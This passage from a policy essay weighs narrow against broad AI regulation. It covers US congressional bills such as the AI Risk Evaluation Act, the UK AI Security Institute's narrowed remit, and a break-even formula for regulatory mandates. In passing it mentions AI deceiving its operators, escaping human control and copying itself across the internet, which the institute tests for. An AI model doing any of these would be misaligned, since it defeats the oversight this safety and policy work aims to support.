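Mark Warner has proposed a fund, with money linked to AI data centres, to pay for retraining, tuition and grants to employers that keep their staff. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican working with Warner, introduced a bill for a commission to identify what Congress could do for workers as AI changes the job market. The commission may have a better chance of passing because it would cost little and wouldn't commit anyone to a policy. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to go much further and pause advanced AI development until there is a federal agency to protect the public from AI risks.

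Hickenlooper also wants a select committee on AI. Structural harms involve tax, labour, competition and technology, which different committees now handle, so a single committee could at least follow the whole problem. It would also help meet Tucker's sixth criterion, that a legislature have committees capable of overseeing an agency. Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer for the Democratic leadership, liked the idea. Ron Wyden, the incoming chairman of the Finance Committee, wanted to see details first, and Ted Cruz said that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense".

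### The AI Risk Evaluation Act: gather evidence first

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed a different division of labour, in which officials would study a wide range of harms and Congress would decide what to do about them. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced on September 29 of that year, would give the Department of Energy 90 days to create a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

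The programme would collect data on how likely each model is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and deception of a model's operators. It also covers "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", so this federal AI mandate would include structural harm.

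The word "and" in that phrase could mean that all three must erode before anything counts, though a court would probably read it more sensibly. "Incident" is also an odd word for slow erosion. The larger problem is that the programme tests models one at a time. Testers can find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, but they cannot find out in a laboratory whether it will depress wages, because that depends on how many employers buy it and what the other models can do. The programme would probably gather good evidence on weapons but little on jobs.

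Congress would keep the important decisions. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law. Within 360 days the secretary would send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, and would update it every year. The plan would have to discuss labour markets, competition and civil liberties. The programme would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, up to and including nationalisation, but could not carry them out. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

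The bill does have one binding requirement. Nobody could release a covered model without joining the programme and supplying any necessary material the secretary requested, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. Release would not depend on the results, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this as pre-market approval. A company that cooperated fully could release its model immediately after receiving an alarming report.

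Officials could still turn this duty into something closer to a veto. The bill does not define "participate", sets no deadline for finishing a test and provides no appeal. A secretary who disliked a company could keep asking for more files and insist that the company was not yet complying. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary on the bill, calls the combination of an information duty and a penalty "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. Congress could reduce the danger by listing the documents a developer must supply and treating participation as complete after a fixed number of days.

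With those changes, the bill would do fairly well on the delegation tests, because officials would mainly collect evidence and Congress would keep the choices about distribution. But the bill provides no new money, and testing before release misses what happens afterwards. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, wants such testing paired with reports of harm from models in use.

Hadfield proposes a registry that would need even less testing. Developers would confidentially tell the government how large each advanced model is, what data they trained it on, and what they know about its abilities and risks. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so officials could stop its sale by suspending the registration. Government experts could then survey the whole field and begin to assess its effects on society. They would still need to combine the registry with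 information about who uses the models and for what.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to the page *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on the legislation-tracking site PolicySoup. Both it and the FRONTIER Act will lapse unless this Congress passes them.

### A narrower name for the UK institute

Some critics of narrow mandates fear that a body told to focus on weapons will stop examining other risks. The UK AI Security Institute is a partial test of this. Ministers narrowed its stated remit in 2025, but it remained a research body without regulatory powers.

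It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised work on all the risks, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The government's founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), named four areas for early evaluations: dangerous capabilities, societal impacts, system security and loss of control. Societal impacts included privacy, effects on democracy and systemic discrimination.

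Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name on February 14, 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in his department covered. In his statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said more broadly that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users.

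People disagreed about how much had changed. According to Fortune (2025), the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology. Five months earlier, the Tony Blair Institute had warned against framing the government institute's role solely in terms of national security.

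The AI Security Institute's later work was broader than its new name suggests. *Our Research Agenda* lists six domains. Three are plainly about security: cyber misuse, criminal misuse, and science that could be used for good or harm. A fourth covers whether autonomous systems could escape human control, and its team has built 50 tasks that test whether a model can copy itself across the internet. A fifth covers how AI might persuade, deceive or subtly steer people, and whether users' emotional bonds with chatbots leave them open to manipulation. The institute later published a large study of AI persuasion in *Science*.

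The sixth domain, societal resilience, was new in 2025. Plans for it included tracking overreliance on AI and threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market. According to a copy of the AI Security Institute's 2026 news feed, the team published an analysis of 177,000 tools that AI agents use in March 2026, to find out what tasks agents perform. Tests of a single model cannot provide this kind of information about how AI is used.

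The narrowing still had some effect. The founding paper's evaluation plans included discrimination, but the new agenda has no team for it. Neither document has a heading for concentrated power, although the 2023 foreword warned that AI could put unaccountable power into the hands of a few.

The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* explains that the societal resilience team also narrows its own work, concentrating on harms it can feasibly track and mitigate. Its four priorities are overreliance in critical systems, emotional dependence, fraud and financial instability, while labour-market effects are among a broader set of risks it is interested in monitoring. Even researchers who are free to study society tend to begin with what they can measure, so statutory lists are not the only reason diffuse harms are neglected.

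This case is only weak evidence of how a regulator would behave, because Kyle narrowed the institute's remit in a ministerial statement, which left staff free to interpret it generously. Officials whose statute named two hazards would find it harder to justify spending money on studying emotional dependence. The 2024 Senate bill addressed this problem by expressly letting its office study dangers it could not regulate. The flexibility of the British arrangement also means that another minister could close the societal resilience team as easily as Kyle changed the institute's name.

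### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows what the choice between a narrow and a broad regulator depends on. Let *s* be the share of all expected harm from AI that falls inside the narrow mandate. The narrow regulator averts a share *n* of that harm, and the legislature averts a share *l* of the rest. A broad regulator would instead avert a share *b* of everything. The narrow mandate averts more harm when

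s·n + (1 − s)·l > b

Suppose the narrow regulator averts half the harm in its mandate (*n* = 0.5), because it has specialist staff and fairly good tests. The legislature averts a tenth of the rest (*l* = 0.1). The broad regulator averts three-tenths of all harm (*b* = 0.3), because it has to spread its staff across subjects that nobody can measure well. If 60% of the harm lies inside the narrow mandate, the narrow arrangement averts 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34 of the total, which is more than the broad regulator averts. If only 40% lies inside, it averts 0.26, which is less. The two arrangements avert the same amount when half the harm lies inside the mandate (*s* = 0.5).

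In general, if *n* is larger than *l*, the break-even point is (b − l) / (n − l). The figures are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which matter.

| Change from the starting figures | Share of harm that must lie inside the mandate |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The legislature averts a fifth of the rest (l = 0.2) | 33% |
| The legislature averts nothing (l = 0) | 60% |
| The broad regulator is better than expected (b = 0.4) | 75% |
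| The narrow regulator is no better than the broad one (n = 0.3) | 100% |

The last row gives a reason for caution about weapons lists in particular. Concentrating on a few hazards is worthwhile only if it makes the regulator better at handling them, and the evidence on biological uplift leaves that in doubt.

The formula leaves out a good deal, including how to estimate *s*. Estimating it means expressing deaths, lost wages and lost political influence in a single unit, which requires a value judgment. A person who thinks a prosperous life under competent machines would be perfectly acceptable will set *s* close to 1, while someone who shares Kulveit and colleagues' fears may set it well below a half.

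The formula also treats *l* as fixed. If slow harms weaken elected government, *l* will fall over time, weakening the case for a narrow mandate. Passing a narrow law might also lower *l*, by letting politicians claim they have dealt with AI, or raise it, by supplying evidence and freeing their time for other subjects. The formula also leaves out the harms done by regulation, such as delayed medicines, and whether a harm is reversible.

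Most importantly, the calculation counts only the harm averted. A citizen might prefer to have elected politicians decide about work and wealth even if an agency would avert more harm, because being governed by people one can vote out has a value of its own. The calculation can show that citizen how much more harm would result from leaving these matters to politicians, but the citizen may find that harm acceptable.

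### Announcing a narrow law as a first step

The Tony Blair Institute's advice to the British government can be read as an attempt to keep *l* from falling. Its joint paper, which drew on people from industry, universities and civil society, accepted that a first bill might deal only with frontier safety. But it recommended that the government present the bill explicitly as an initial part of a wider programme, with a timetable for filling the other gaps during the same parliament. It also advised against the title "AI bill", which would suggest that Parliament had dealt with the whole subject, and suggested something like "frontier-AI safety bill" instead.

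The paper also called for more money for the regulators that oversee AI in particular sectors. The government had given them an initial £10 million, compared with £400 million for the AI Safety Institute until the end of the decade. The two sums cover different purposes and periods, but a government that spends so unevenly should not expect the neglected regulators to catch the risks that the institute leaves out.

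A published timetable does not bind anyone, and the next government can drop it. Legislators could give it more weight by writing dates into the narrow law. The law could also require ministers to report every year on employment, market concentration and dependence on AI, and guarantee a debate and a vote on each report. This could not make legislators agree on a response, but they would have to go on record about harms they might otherwise never debate.
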